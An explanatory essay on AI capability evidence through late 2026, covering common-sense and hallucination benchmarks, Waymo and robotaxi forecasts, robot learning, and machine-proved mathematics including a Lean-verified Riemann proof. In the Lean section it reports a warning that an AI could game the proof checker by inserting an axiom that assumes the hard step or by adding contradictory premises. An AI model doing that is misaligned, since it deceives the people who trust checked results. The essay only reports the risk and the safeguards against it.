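A single question can make a model look better or worse than it is. For instance, a model that always recommends driving would pass any question where driving is the right answer. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore wrote 100 pairs of questions for *The Model Says Walk*. In one version a hidden fact decides the answer, and in the other a small change makes that fact irrelevant. Someone collecting a couch needs a vehicle, for example, but someone collecting a lamp can carry it. A model that recognises what matters should change its answer. The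 researchers measured this with selectivity, which is the rate at which a model chose the more demanding option, such as driving, in the first version minus the rate in the second. A perfect score is 1, and a model that ignores the hidden fact gets 0.

| | Chose the demanding option when necessary | Chose it when unnecessary | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.876 |
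| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.410 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.867 |

The best model slightly outscored the human raters, while the other nine did worse. The comparison favours people, because Li and colleagues kept only questions on which their raters largely agreed. All ten models made the opposite of the car wash mistake, applying a requirement that no longer held, more often than the mistake itself. But they still had trouble when an object had to be at the destination. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car, the models chose driving only 46 per cent of the time on average.

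The researchers also varied the distance to the car wash for seven models whose internal probabilities they could read. The right answer is to drive whether the car wash is 10 metres away or 100 kilometres. The models' preference for walking declined smoothly with distance, much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop. In six models, driving became the favoured answer only at distances between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The need for the car made driving more likely at every distance, but it did not rule out walking as it would for a person.

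This is the best current evidence for Dreyfus's view of relevance. A model with learned weights avoids the regress, but it can treat a decisive fact as one consideration among several. The evidence is limited because the seven models were fairly small and the larger study did not include the GPT-6 or Claude Fable models. An error rate also doesn't establish a barrier, since a machine that recognises most hidden requirements has already done what the barrier claim said was impossible.

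Confident false statements are a more familiar problem. Adam Kalai and colleagues, in OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), trace them partly to training. An obscure person's birthday follows no pattern, so a model that has not memorised it can only guess. Most tests also reward guessing. If a model has a 25 per cent chance of being right, a guess earns 0.25 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. If tests deducted a point for each wrong answer, the same guess would lose half a point on average.

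OpenAI reported that, on a test of short factual questions, its small model o4-mini answered 24 per cent correctly and 75 per cent wrongly. A later small model, GPT-5-thinking-mini, answered 22 per cent correctly but only 26 per cent wrongly, because it declined to answer the rest. Both models date from 2025, so their error rates are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. But the comparison shows that developers can greatly reduce false statements without adding knowledge, if they reward a model for admitting ignorance.

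A related fault is that models go along with a user's false assumption. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, gave 12 models 1,145 requests for impossible plans, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or paying with photographs of banknotes. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, objected and refused in 54.8 per cent of cases. GLM-5.1 recognised the problem but went along with the plan in 44 per cent of cases.

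Those figures don't show how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use, because the researchers rewrote the requests until they fooled a strong model. The models usually got the physical facts right when asked about them separately, so Wu and colleagues conclude that the models knew the facts but the wording of the task kept them from using that knowledge. Adding simple instructions helped considerably, but every task in the test was impossible, so it could not show whether the same instructions also made models object to plans that would have worked. When Li and colleagues checked for this with their paired questions, only one of twelve combinations of model and instruction clearly improved selectivity, and the improvement was small.

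Tests of everyday reasoning have become harder to use as evidence that the best models lack common sense. SimpleBench has more than 200 multiple-choice questions about physical situations, social situations and verbal tricks. Its website once described it as a test on which ordinary people beat every model, but that claim is now crossed out. Tabbit lists scores of 86.6 per cent for Claude Fable 5.1 and 86.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra Pro, compared with 83.7 per cent for people. The human score comes from only nine participants, so the result is better described as a tie than a win for the models.

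Reliability is still a weakness. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), published by Google DeepMind in November, tested 18 models on 544 elementary questions, drawn from those that at least one leading model had got wrong earlier in the year. The top five models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single attempt, but their average fell to 85.8 per cent when they had to succeed consistently across groups of four closely related questions. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra led with 92.4 per cent.

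A small error rate would produce much of that drop. If mistakes were independent, a model that answered 97 per cent of questions correctly would get four in a row right only 89 per cent of the time. That may be good enough for a conversation, in which the user can object, but it is a problem for a program that has to take hundreds of steps without supervision.

Kelly and colleagues found that 73 per cent of the remaining mistakes came from visual perception, in tasks such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Few were about language. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with the visual tasks than with questions about text.

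## Self-driving cars and robots

Driverless cars need to be more reliable than chatbots, whose users can ignore an occasional mistake, because a mistake in driving can kill someone. Large companies also made more confident promises about driving, with specific dates, than about any other open task, and they failed to keep most of them. Sceptics judged the timing better for driving than they had for games, medical images or language.

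### What companies and sceptics forecast

In January 2018 Rodney Brooks, the MIT roboticist whose group had built Cog, published dated predictions about cars, robots and spaceflight, and promised to score them every year until 2050. He wrote in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (Brooks, 2022) that he was reacting to what he saw as immense hype. In most of the predictions, he named a year and said that something would not happen before it.

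| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, 2012 | Ordinary people will use self-driving cars within five years | Waymo, Google's sister company, opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix in 2020 |
| Ford, 2016 | A ride-hailing fleet without steering wheels in 2021 | Argo AI, the venture building the system, closed in 2022 |
| John Zimmer, Lyft, 2016 | Most Lyft rides will be in self-driving cars within five years | People still drove almost all of them in 2021 |
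| General Motors, 2017 | Driverless taxis in big cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022; GM disbanded it in 2024 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2019 | More than a million robotaxis in 2020 | There were none |
| Brooks, 2018 | A restricted driverless taxi service in a major US city, no earlier than 2021 | Right, unless the Phoenix suburbs count |
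| Brooks, 2018 | Such services in 10 major US cities, no earlier than 2025 | Right: Waymo served five in 2025 |
| Brooks, 2018 | Such services in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities, no earlier than 2028 | Very likely right: Waymo served 15 in October 2026 |
| Brooks, 2018 | A driverless taxi in a major US city with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points, no earlier than 2032 | Wrong on a plain reading |

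By 2016 several companies had cars that could complete ordinary journeys with an engineer ready to take over, and their executives expected to remove the engineer within a few years. But getting a car to drive well most of the time took much less work than getting it to cope with everything else. Bar-Hillel had made a similar complaint about machine translation.

Brooks did far better, but his way of scoring favours him. A prediction that something will happen "no earlier than 2028" is right if the event happens in 2028, in 2060 or never. About seven years after making the predictions, he also added a category called "hemming and hawing" for things that seem to have happened early but are not, in his view, what companies promised. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks argues that Waymo's cars don't really drive themselves, because remote staff send them instructions and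 gig workers shut doors that passengers leave open.

His description of the service is fair. But Waymo's customers in San Francisco can already choose where to start and end a trip with nobody in the driver's seat, and most readers in 2018 would have taken his 2032 prediction to mean that kind of service. He judged his prediction about fifty cities more strictly, agreeing to count services that use remote help.

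Forecasts made after the technology worked have also been too optimistic. Waymo's weekly rides grew 25-fold in the two years to April 2025, and eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* extrapolated that growth to a million rides a week by early 2026. In its *2025 year in review* (2025), Waymo expected to reach a million by the end of 2026. According to FutureSearch, which tracks the company's announcements, the official weekly figure stayed at about 500,000 from March to November 2026.

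### Why the methods that won at go were not enough

A go program can lose a million practice games without harming anyone, but a car can't learn to avoid children by trial and error on real roads, because its mistakes could kill them. Developers can let it practise in simulation, though the results are only as good as the simulated drivers, cyclists and pedestrians.

Results from simulated driving can be hard to interpret. *TeraSim* (2025) tested the planning software from Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, in about 6,000 simulated episodes. The software received perfect information about traffic lights and nearby objects, so errors in perception didn't cause its crashes. It still crashed about once every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. The software may be that bad, or the simulated traffic may behave unlike real traffic, and the simulation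 alone can't establish which.

Driving also has no score like the result of a game. A car rewarded only for avoiding crashes would learn to stay parked. Developers have to weigh safety against speed, comfort and the convenience of other road users, and a car can get this balance wrong without crashing. Brooks describes Waymos causing hours-long traffic jams across the north of San Francisco on 4 July 2026, when crowds came to watch the fireworks.

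The worst outcomes are also too rare to learn from directly. In a widely used calculation, the American rate is about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven, or one death in almost 92 million miles. Someone who drives 13,000 miles a year would take about 7,000 years to cover that distance. A car can therefore handle every situation its developers have thought of and still have dangerous faults that nobody has seen.

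Waymo's engineers combined cameras, radar and laser sensors with detailed maps, and used neural networks to recognise objects and predict what other road users would do. These networks learned from examples, as AlphaGo partly did, but driving had no equivalent of AlphaGo's self-play. The claim that methods from formal domains don't carry over to other domains is therefore only partly right about driving.

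### How many miles would show that a car is safe

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their reliability. Suppose a car is exactly as dangerous as human drivers. If deaths occur independently at a rate r per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is

P(no deaths) = e^(−rn)

To be 95 per cent confident that the car is no worse than people, testers need a distance at which a car as dangerous as people would have only a 5 per cent chance of a clean record:

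n = −ln(0.05) / r = 3.00 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to travel about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred test cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If one person died during the test, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence before companies put the cars on sale.

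The required distance depends on whether one counts deaths or fatal crashes, and on the level of confidence one wants. Driverless Future, a website about the technology, objects that the RAND calculation uses deaths, though one crash can kill several people. Counting fatal crashes instead raises the distance to about 290 million miles, and accepting 50 per cent confidence lowers it to 67 million.

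Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, almost the distance in the RAND calculation, but this doesn't complete the test because people have died in crashes involving its cars. In January 2025, for example, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. The human death rate includes victims of other people's driving, so a fair count has to include such deaths for Waymo. The human rate also covers freeways and country roads, while Waymo has driven mostly on city streets.

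### The record in late 2026

Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so comparing them gives a clearer result sooner. Waymo compares its crashes with police-recorded crashes involving human drivers in the same areas, after adjusting for where in each city its cars drive most.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
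| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Those rates imply about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo avoided the most injury crashes at intersections, where it had 15 instead of an expected 404. The smallest percentage reduction was in front-to-rear collisions, with 88 instead of an expected 169.

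Waymo's own researchers made the comparison, but they published the method in peer-reviewed papers and released the data. The result has also been stable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), an outside analysis of crash types, cites a peer-reviewed study that found 80 per cent fewer injury crashes after only 7.1 million miles. The analysis itself uses reports from every operator and finds a pattern consistent with Waymo's large improvement at intersections.

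Insurance claims provide a partly separate check. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re that covered 25.3 million miles. The study found 92 per cent fewer injury claims than for drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than for people driving the newest cars, so modern safety features explain little of the difference. In a review of Waymo's 45 most serious crashes over several months, the newsletter Understanding AI wrote that the crash most clearly the company's fault was arguably one in which a wheel had come off.

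The safety evidence is strong for the streets where the cars operate. It doesn't show that the cars are safer than an alert, sober driver, because the benchmark includes drunk and tired drivers. The comparison also excludes freeways, and none of the five areas gets much snow.

Waymo is by far the largest American operator. It was running in 15 US cities in late October (Hong 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). Amazon's Zoox was much smaller. Brooks wrote in mid-2026 that Tesla still had people sitting in its supposedly driverless taxis or following them in another car. In China, Baidu reported 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025.

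### What the cars still need people for

Waymo's cars can ask remote staff for advice when they are unsure what to do. According to California's figures for the third quarter of 2026, analysed in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026), the cars stopped for remote assistance 161,824 times, or about once every 200 miles and four times every 100 rides.

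The arrangement can fail when many cars need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars encountered more than 7,000 dark traffic lights. The cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes asked a person to confirm. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) quotes Waymo's explanation that the requests formed a backlog and the delays added to the congestion. The staff were supplying what Dreyfus thought machines lacked, a sense of which fact mattered. Cars normally have to wait for a green light, but waiting is pointless when the power is out.

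Roadworks have caused more serious trouble. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, stopped them in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones, and resumed in late July after a software recall. On 5 November 2026 three of its cars drove into a closed section of freeway near Burlingame, causing no injuries, and the next day another tried to pass police cars holding back traffic. California then banned Waymo from freeways, and the company paused freeway rides everywhere (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). The cars had repeated a mistake that the recall was supposed to fix, and any human driver would know that cones and workers override lane markings.

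Waymo also has to prepare before it expands. Its plan for Germany began with mapping streets and testing with specialist drivers at the wheel, according to Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). Quartz (2026) notes that the safety data come only from urban roads that the company had mapped in advance. Mapping makes driving a somewhat more closed task, because the positions of kerbs and traffic lights are already known. But what a cyclist will do can't be mapped in advance, so the barrier claim is still false for driving in these cities.

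### Moravec's paradox

Robots that handle objects have made slower progress than self-driving cars. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. This observation became known as Moravec's paradox.

He attributed this to evolution. Animals have been evolving to see, balance and grasp for hundreds of millions of years, so people do these things well and without noticing the effort. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people find it hard because they have not evolved to do it well. How hard a task feels is therefore a poor guide to how hard it will be to automate.

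Moravec's paradox supports the claim of a gap between formal domains and everyday ones, and it is consistent with Dreyfus's view that everyday skill is more basic than chess. But Moravec, who regarded the brain's work in seeing and moving as a very large computation, drew a different conclusion from Dreyfus and expected robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years.

### How robots learn from video and language

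Engineers used to program a robot for each task, which worked in factories where every part arrived in the same place. Many recent systems instead adapt the kind of model behind chatbots:

1. Developers start with a model trained on text and images from the internet. It can already recognise a mug and has learned that dirty dishes go in a sink.
2. People operate robots by remote control while the developers record the camera images, the instruction and every movement.
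3. The developers convert the movements into numbers that the model can produce as it produces words, and train it to predict them.
4. The robot repeatedly gives the model a new camera image and the instruction, and carries out the movement it predicts.

Google DeepMind's RT-2, introduced in 2023, was trained on internet text and images as well as robot data. In the company's tests, it succeeded 62 per cent of the time in situations missing from the robot data, compared with 32 per cent for an earlier model without the internet training. This matters for the argument about formal domains because knowledge learned from predicting words and describing pictures made a robot more competent.

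In 2025 Meta trained a model called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video to predict what would happen next, then added 62 hours of robot recordings. A robot uses the model to predict the results of possible movements and picks the one whose result should best match a picture of the goal. This resembles a game program's look-ahead, except that the model has learned approximate rules from video. Meta reported success rates of 65 to 80 per cent at picking up unfamiliar objects and putting them down in unfamiliar places.

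The company Physical Intelligence tested its π0.5 model in real homes that were not in its training data. The robot put dishes in sinks, wiped up spills and made beds, though it often made mistakes. The company found that after training in about 100 different homes, the model did roughly as well in a new home as a version trained in that home.

Factory work is easier for robots because the surroundings stay the same. In November 2025 the robot maker Figure reported that its humanoids had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW plant in South Carolina. The work was useful but limited to one task at one station.

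The developers measured all these results themselves. The figures date from 2023 to 2025, so they are better treated as a minimum for late 2026, but they are still well below what a household would need. A robot that succeeds at 80 per cent of its attempts to move an object would clear ten objects from a table without a failure only about one time in nine. Some failures, such as missing a spoon, can be fixed by trying again, but dropping a glass can't.

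### Late or never

Sceptics now often say that practical tasks have proved them right, even though games did not. Brooks makes the best case for this in robotics. He co-founded one company that has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes and another that makes mobile robots for warehouses and factories, so he has unusual experience with robots but also a commercial interest in doubting humanoids.

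In January 2026 he wrote that humanoid robots had not demonstrated any practical work, and that whenever they handled objects in live demonstrations, people were operating them remotely. The first claim was too strong if Figure's account of the BMW plant is accurate. By mid-year he still saw no reliable demonstration of a robot helping an elderly person in or out of bed, or carrying a parcel from a van and leaving it inside a house's front door. He dismissed the homes in promotional videos as film sets with wide, clear walkways. The π0.5 tests took place in real homes, but the robot had wheels, and nobody had shown it coping with the stairs and clutter found in almost every American house.

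Brooks also argues that companies are collecting the wrong data, because people grasp objects partly by touch, which ordinary video doesn't record. He predicts that deployed robots' dexterity will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036. The results so far are compatible with that forecast but don't confirm it, because success rates have risen as developers have added more varied data, and nobody knows how much further they will rise.

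His position is about timing and particular designs. He writes that he is "not at all negative" about the future of robots, so a capable household robot in 2045 would be consistent with his view, though it would prove wrong anyone who had said that machines could never do such work. In 2018, the evidence fitted both the claim that driverless taxis were late and the claim that they would never come. Since then, companies have carried millions of passengers without drivers, so only the first claim was right.

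## Mathematics and programming

Mathematics is as formal as chess, because axioms and the rules of logic settle whether a proof is valid. Sceptics now often use this to explain why machines do well at mathematics, but they once counted original proofs among the hard cases. In 1972 Dreyfus cited the failure "to prove any interesting theorems" as evidence that AI was in trouble. He grouped theorems that have no mechanical proof procedure with chess, and thought both called for intuition.

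Simon predicted that a computer would prove an important new theorem by 1967, but none did. The best candidate in the decades that followed was a 1996 proof of the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, by a program at Argonne National Laboratory. Machines did not regularly prove important theorems until 2026, after developers had learned to train language models by trial and error.

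### Training on tasks that a program can grade

A model that has only learned to predict text imitates the mathematics people have written, including their mistakes. To improve it further, developers give it problems whose answers a program can grade. The model makes many attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely and the failed ones less likely. AlphaGo's second stage of training worked the same way, and the rules of go determined which attempts had succeeded.

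In a common version, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in 2024, the training program compares each attempt with the model's other attempts at the same problem. Suppose the model tries a problem eight times and gets it right twice, earning 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

- Mean reward: 2 / 8 = 0.25
- Standard deviation: √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433
- Advantage of a right answer: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73
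- Advantage of a wrong answer: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58

The advantage determines how strongly training changes the probability of an attempt, and in which direction. It depends on how often the model succeeds:

| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 8 | 0 | none to penalise |

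A rare success changes the model more than a routine one. If every attempt fails, the model learns nothing, so developers need problems it can solve some of the time. Mathematics has plenty of these at every level, from school exercises to research.

### What a proof checker adds

A program can grade a numerical answer by comparing it with the correct one. Proofs are harder to grade, because any line can contain a mistake and experts may need months to find it. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, removes most of this difficulty. Its users write definitions, theorems and proofs as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from earlier steps and the axioms.

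Developers can use Lean to grade proofs during training. DeepMind's AlphaProof, which helped reach silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, combined a language model with AlphaZero's learning method and used Lean to check the proofs. AlphaZero's method clearly carried over from board games to another domain, though that domain is also formal.

Lean also lets people trust a proof that nobody has read. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) gives this as a reason for Lean's growing use with AI, along with its shared library of results that any later proof can build on.

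Lean only checks that a proof establishes the formal statement in the file, which may not be the one people wanted proved. Jason Rute (2025), writing in the Lean community's online chat, warned that an AI system might exploit this by adding an axiom that assumes the hard part or putting contradictory conditions before the theorem. A theorem that begins "let n be a whole number that is both even and odd" can have any conclusion, because no such number exists, and Lean will correctly accept the proof.

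### Karpathy's thesis

Andrej Karpathy, who had listed the special features of go in 2017, put forward a more general idea in November 2025. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, Karpathy called verifiability the most predictive feature of how well AI will do at a task. He gave three conditions that let a model practise:

- The task is resettable, so the model can start again.
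- It is efficient, so the model can make many attempts.
- It is rewardable, so an automated process can grade each attempt.

A proof in Lean meets all three conditions, but running a shop meets none of them, because the owner can't go back and retry a month, a year's trading takes a year, and no program can grade the result.

Karpathy's thesis is the modern form of the gap claim, with "checkable" in place of "formal". Karpathy, who co-founded OpenAI and led Tesla's work on self-driving, is not a sceptic about AI. His thesis is about which skills machines will acquire first, and it sets no limit on what they can eventually learn. It fits the record better than the older version because it explains why AI learned to find tumours in mammograms, a task that is checkable but not formal.

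### From the Olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis

In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. Only a few years earlier, people had mocked the best models for failing to multiply numbers consistently, according to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026).

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, thought the medals impressive but warned against reading too much into them. He wrote "Obviously not" in answer to whether an AI-generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis was now clearly on the horizon (reproduced in Willison, 2025). Contestants spend about an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. Litt suspected that AI faced much the same obstacles in research as in many other jobs: long context, long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards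 and a lack of training data. He thought developers might overcome some or all of these soon, or might already have done so.

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It is the conjecture that the points where the zeta function equals zero, apart from a simple family that mathematicians already understood, all lie on a single line. If they do, the number of primes up to x never differs from a standard estimate by much more than √x.

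The first signs of research ability were easy to dismiss. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, recalls in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (2026) that many early "solutions" to problems posed by Paul Erdős were answers that a model had found in the existing literature. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (April 2026), Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, described "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". But by May, Gowers had raised his opinion considerably, after ChatGPT produced a piece of PhD-level research in about an hour with no serious mathematical help from him.

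Later that month, OpenAI's model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In June, the best model solved six or seven of the ten research problems in the second round of a test called First Proof (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*). OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems in August. The same month, an unreleased version of Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, though it made progress on a related problem. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago".

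In September OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for a flowing fluid can break down. It is one of the seven Millennium problems, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each one. OpenAI's result covers a fluid under a smooth external force, which the official statement of the problem allows. *AI, Cryptography and the Urgent Race to Rekey* (Hutchison, 2026) reports that the agents took about 88 hours. In November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*).

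On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *Mathslopapocalypse* (Grossman, 2026) reports that OpenAI retracted three of the papers and revised 14 more within a day. The release also gave the number of problems the model had attempted, the kind of figure Tao had found missing in April. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts it at about 4,000, so the model made progress on roughly 9 per cent. It fully solved 63 per cent of the 372, and 42 per cent of the results came with a complete proof in Lean. The same paper estimates, very roughly, that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing.

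A low success rate does little harm in mathematics, where a checker can discard the failures, though it would be disastrous for a driver. If a model has a 5 per cent chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, a hundred attempts will produce at least one proof 99.4 per cent of the time. Without a checker, somebody would have to pick out the sound proofs, about five, from a hundred plausible ones.

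### The proof and the forecasts

On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude over about 41 days. By his account, he set the initial direction by combining two ideas in a simplified setting and then identifying the real setting where they might work together. Toward the end, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced" him.

He published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the people who maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks, which address the dangers that Rute had described:

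- Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
- Several proof checkers accepted the proof, including two that come with formal proofs of their own reliability.

*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project in which people wrote the formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis. They wrote it well before anyone had a proof, so Claude could not have chosen an easier statement to prove. Finding the proof took weeks, but one independent checker accepted it in less than 28 minutes, according to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

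Hardly anyone had expected this so soon. Williams reports that Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, had estimated a 10 per cent chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year.

Litt's remark is hard to judge because he made only a hedged claim that the proof wasn't clearly coming, not a prediction that it was far away. Still, the proof arrived sixteen months later, and the word "obviously" suggests more confidence than the evidence allowed.

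Litt's list of obstacles is more useful than his verdict. Mathematics is unusual in having clear rewards, and graded attempts can make up for a lack of training data. But long context, planning and consistency are obstacles in open domains too, as he wrote, and a 41-day project would test all three. If AI systems are overcoming these obstacles in mathematics, that is some evidence that they can do so in other work. The evidence is weaker because Alpöge chose the direction and Lean could catch errors that would go unnoticed in most jobs.

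The Riemann proof was one of many results. djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the six months to early December, more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous annual record was four. The problems are ranked by how often papers mention them, a crude measure of importance, and people found some of the solutions with heavy AI assistance, but neither limitation could explain an increase of this size.

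### Which problems models solve

Shortly after OpenAI's ten results in August, Gowers (2026) noted in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that almost all of the most famous problems language models had solved were conjectures they had disproved with a counterexample. A single counterexample is enough to disprove a claim about every object of some kind. OpenAI's model had refuted the unit distance conjecture in this way, and AI had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about polynomials.

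Gowers doubted that models had a special ability to find counterexamples, because almost every kind of proof requires mathematicians to search for something. To show that every object with property P also has property Q, for instance, they may search for a third property that links the two. He thought it more likely that models were benefiting from their broad knowledge of mathematics and their speed, which lets them try many unpromising ideas until one works. These strengths suit some ways of finding an example, such as testing the standard ones or picking one at random. They help less when a mathematician has to start with a poor guess, then repeatedly work out what is wrong with it and repair it.

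Gowers thought models still lacked a "nose" for whether an approach is getting anywhere, which people use to abandon most branches of a huge search early. ChatGPT often told him that it had reduced his question to a narrower one. This sounded promising at first, but less so after five reductions without obvious progress.

This is close to Dreyfus's explanation of how masters play chess, but Gowers drew a much weaker conclusion from it. He thought models would probably overcome the problem quite soon. One difficulty he saw is that they learn from finished papers, which leave out the dead ends. Trial-and-error training gives a model plenty of dead ends, but rewarding only the final result doesn't teach it to avoid wasting effort. Gowers suggested penalising wasted effort as well. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* points out that some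 journalists nevertheless presented him as a sceptic.

The pattern he had noticed soon faded. Only 21 per cent of OpenAI's October results were counterexamples. djbinder found that, among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis rather than refuting it.

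Gowers also said that a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem in combinatorics would convince him that models had cleared the hurdle. That solution used a method unlike anything he had considered and set off a flurry of further work. The Riemann proof may qualify, but nobody understands it well enough yet to say. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a version in ordinary mathematical writing ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page draft guide, written with the help of three AI systems, that still relies on thirteen statements it doesn't prove.

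### Solving problems and choosing them

Three days after OpenAI's October release, the astrophysicist Adam Frank (2026) repeated the old argument almost unchanged in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?* He wrote that mathematics, like chess, has formal rules and so "was always going to be susceptible" to machines that apply rules step by step. He concluded that the results mean little for the rest of science, which deals with a messy physical world.

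The words "always going to be" are hard to accept because mathematics was just as formal in 1972, when Dreyfus cited the lack of interesting theorems as evidence against AI. Forecasters in 2026 still thought another Millennium problem was unlikely to be solved that year. Frank's description of the method is also out of date. It fits the logic programs of the 1950s, but a machine that only applied rules of inference would generate too many valid but useless steps to search through. Language models learn which steps are worth trying, and only the checking is mechanical.

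The difference in method matters to the claim that success in formal domains is no evidence of general ability. Claude and ChatGPT can also translate, give advice and write programs, which Deep Blue could not, so their proofs are better evidence of general ability than its victory was. Whether training on mathematics improves their other skills is a separate question.

Frank is more convincing about experiments. Nobody can deduce from axioms how a new drug will affect people's lungs, and better mathematics would not shorten Insilico's final trial. This supports the gap claim for experimental science, though slow trials delay human researchers as much as they delay machines.

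Others drew a distinction within mathematics. In *AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (August 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the mathematician Kasra Rafi argued that AI was strong at recombining known ideas but had not yet built a substantial new theory. Their example was the unit distance conjecture. The counterexample uses algebraic number theory, and an expert in that field would probably have found it if they had looked. But such an expert had no particular reason to work on a problem about points in a plane, while a model can draw on both fields.

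They called this a real form of creativity and guessed that AI would develop the deeper kind "sooner rather than later". Their description of the results up to August was reasonable, but it is less clear that it covers the Riemann proof. Tao had said in March that such a proof would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Alpöge describes the argument as a descendant of an earlier one by Sergei Stepanov, with new ideas and tools from elsewhere in number theory, which sounds more like a new connection than a new type of mathematics.

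People also do much of their mathematics by recombination. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer recalls the saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again. He found one of his own tricks in two of OpenAI's October solutions, to problems that "could not be farther apart", and called those solutions "deeply creative".

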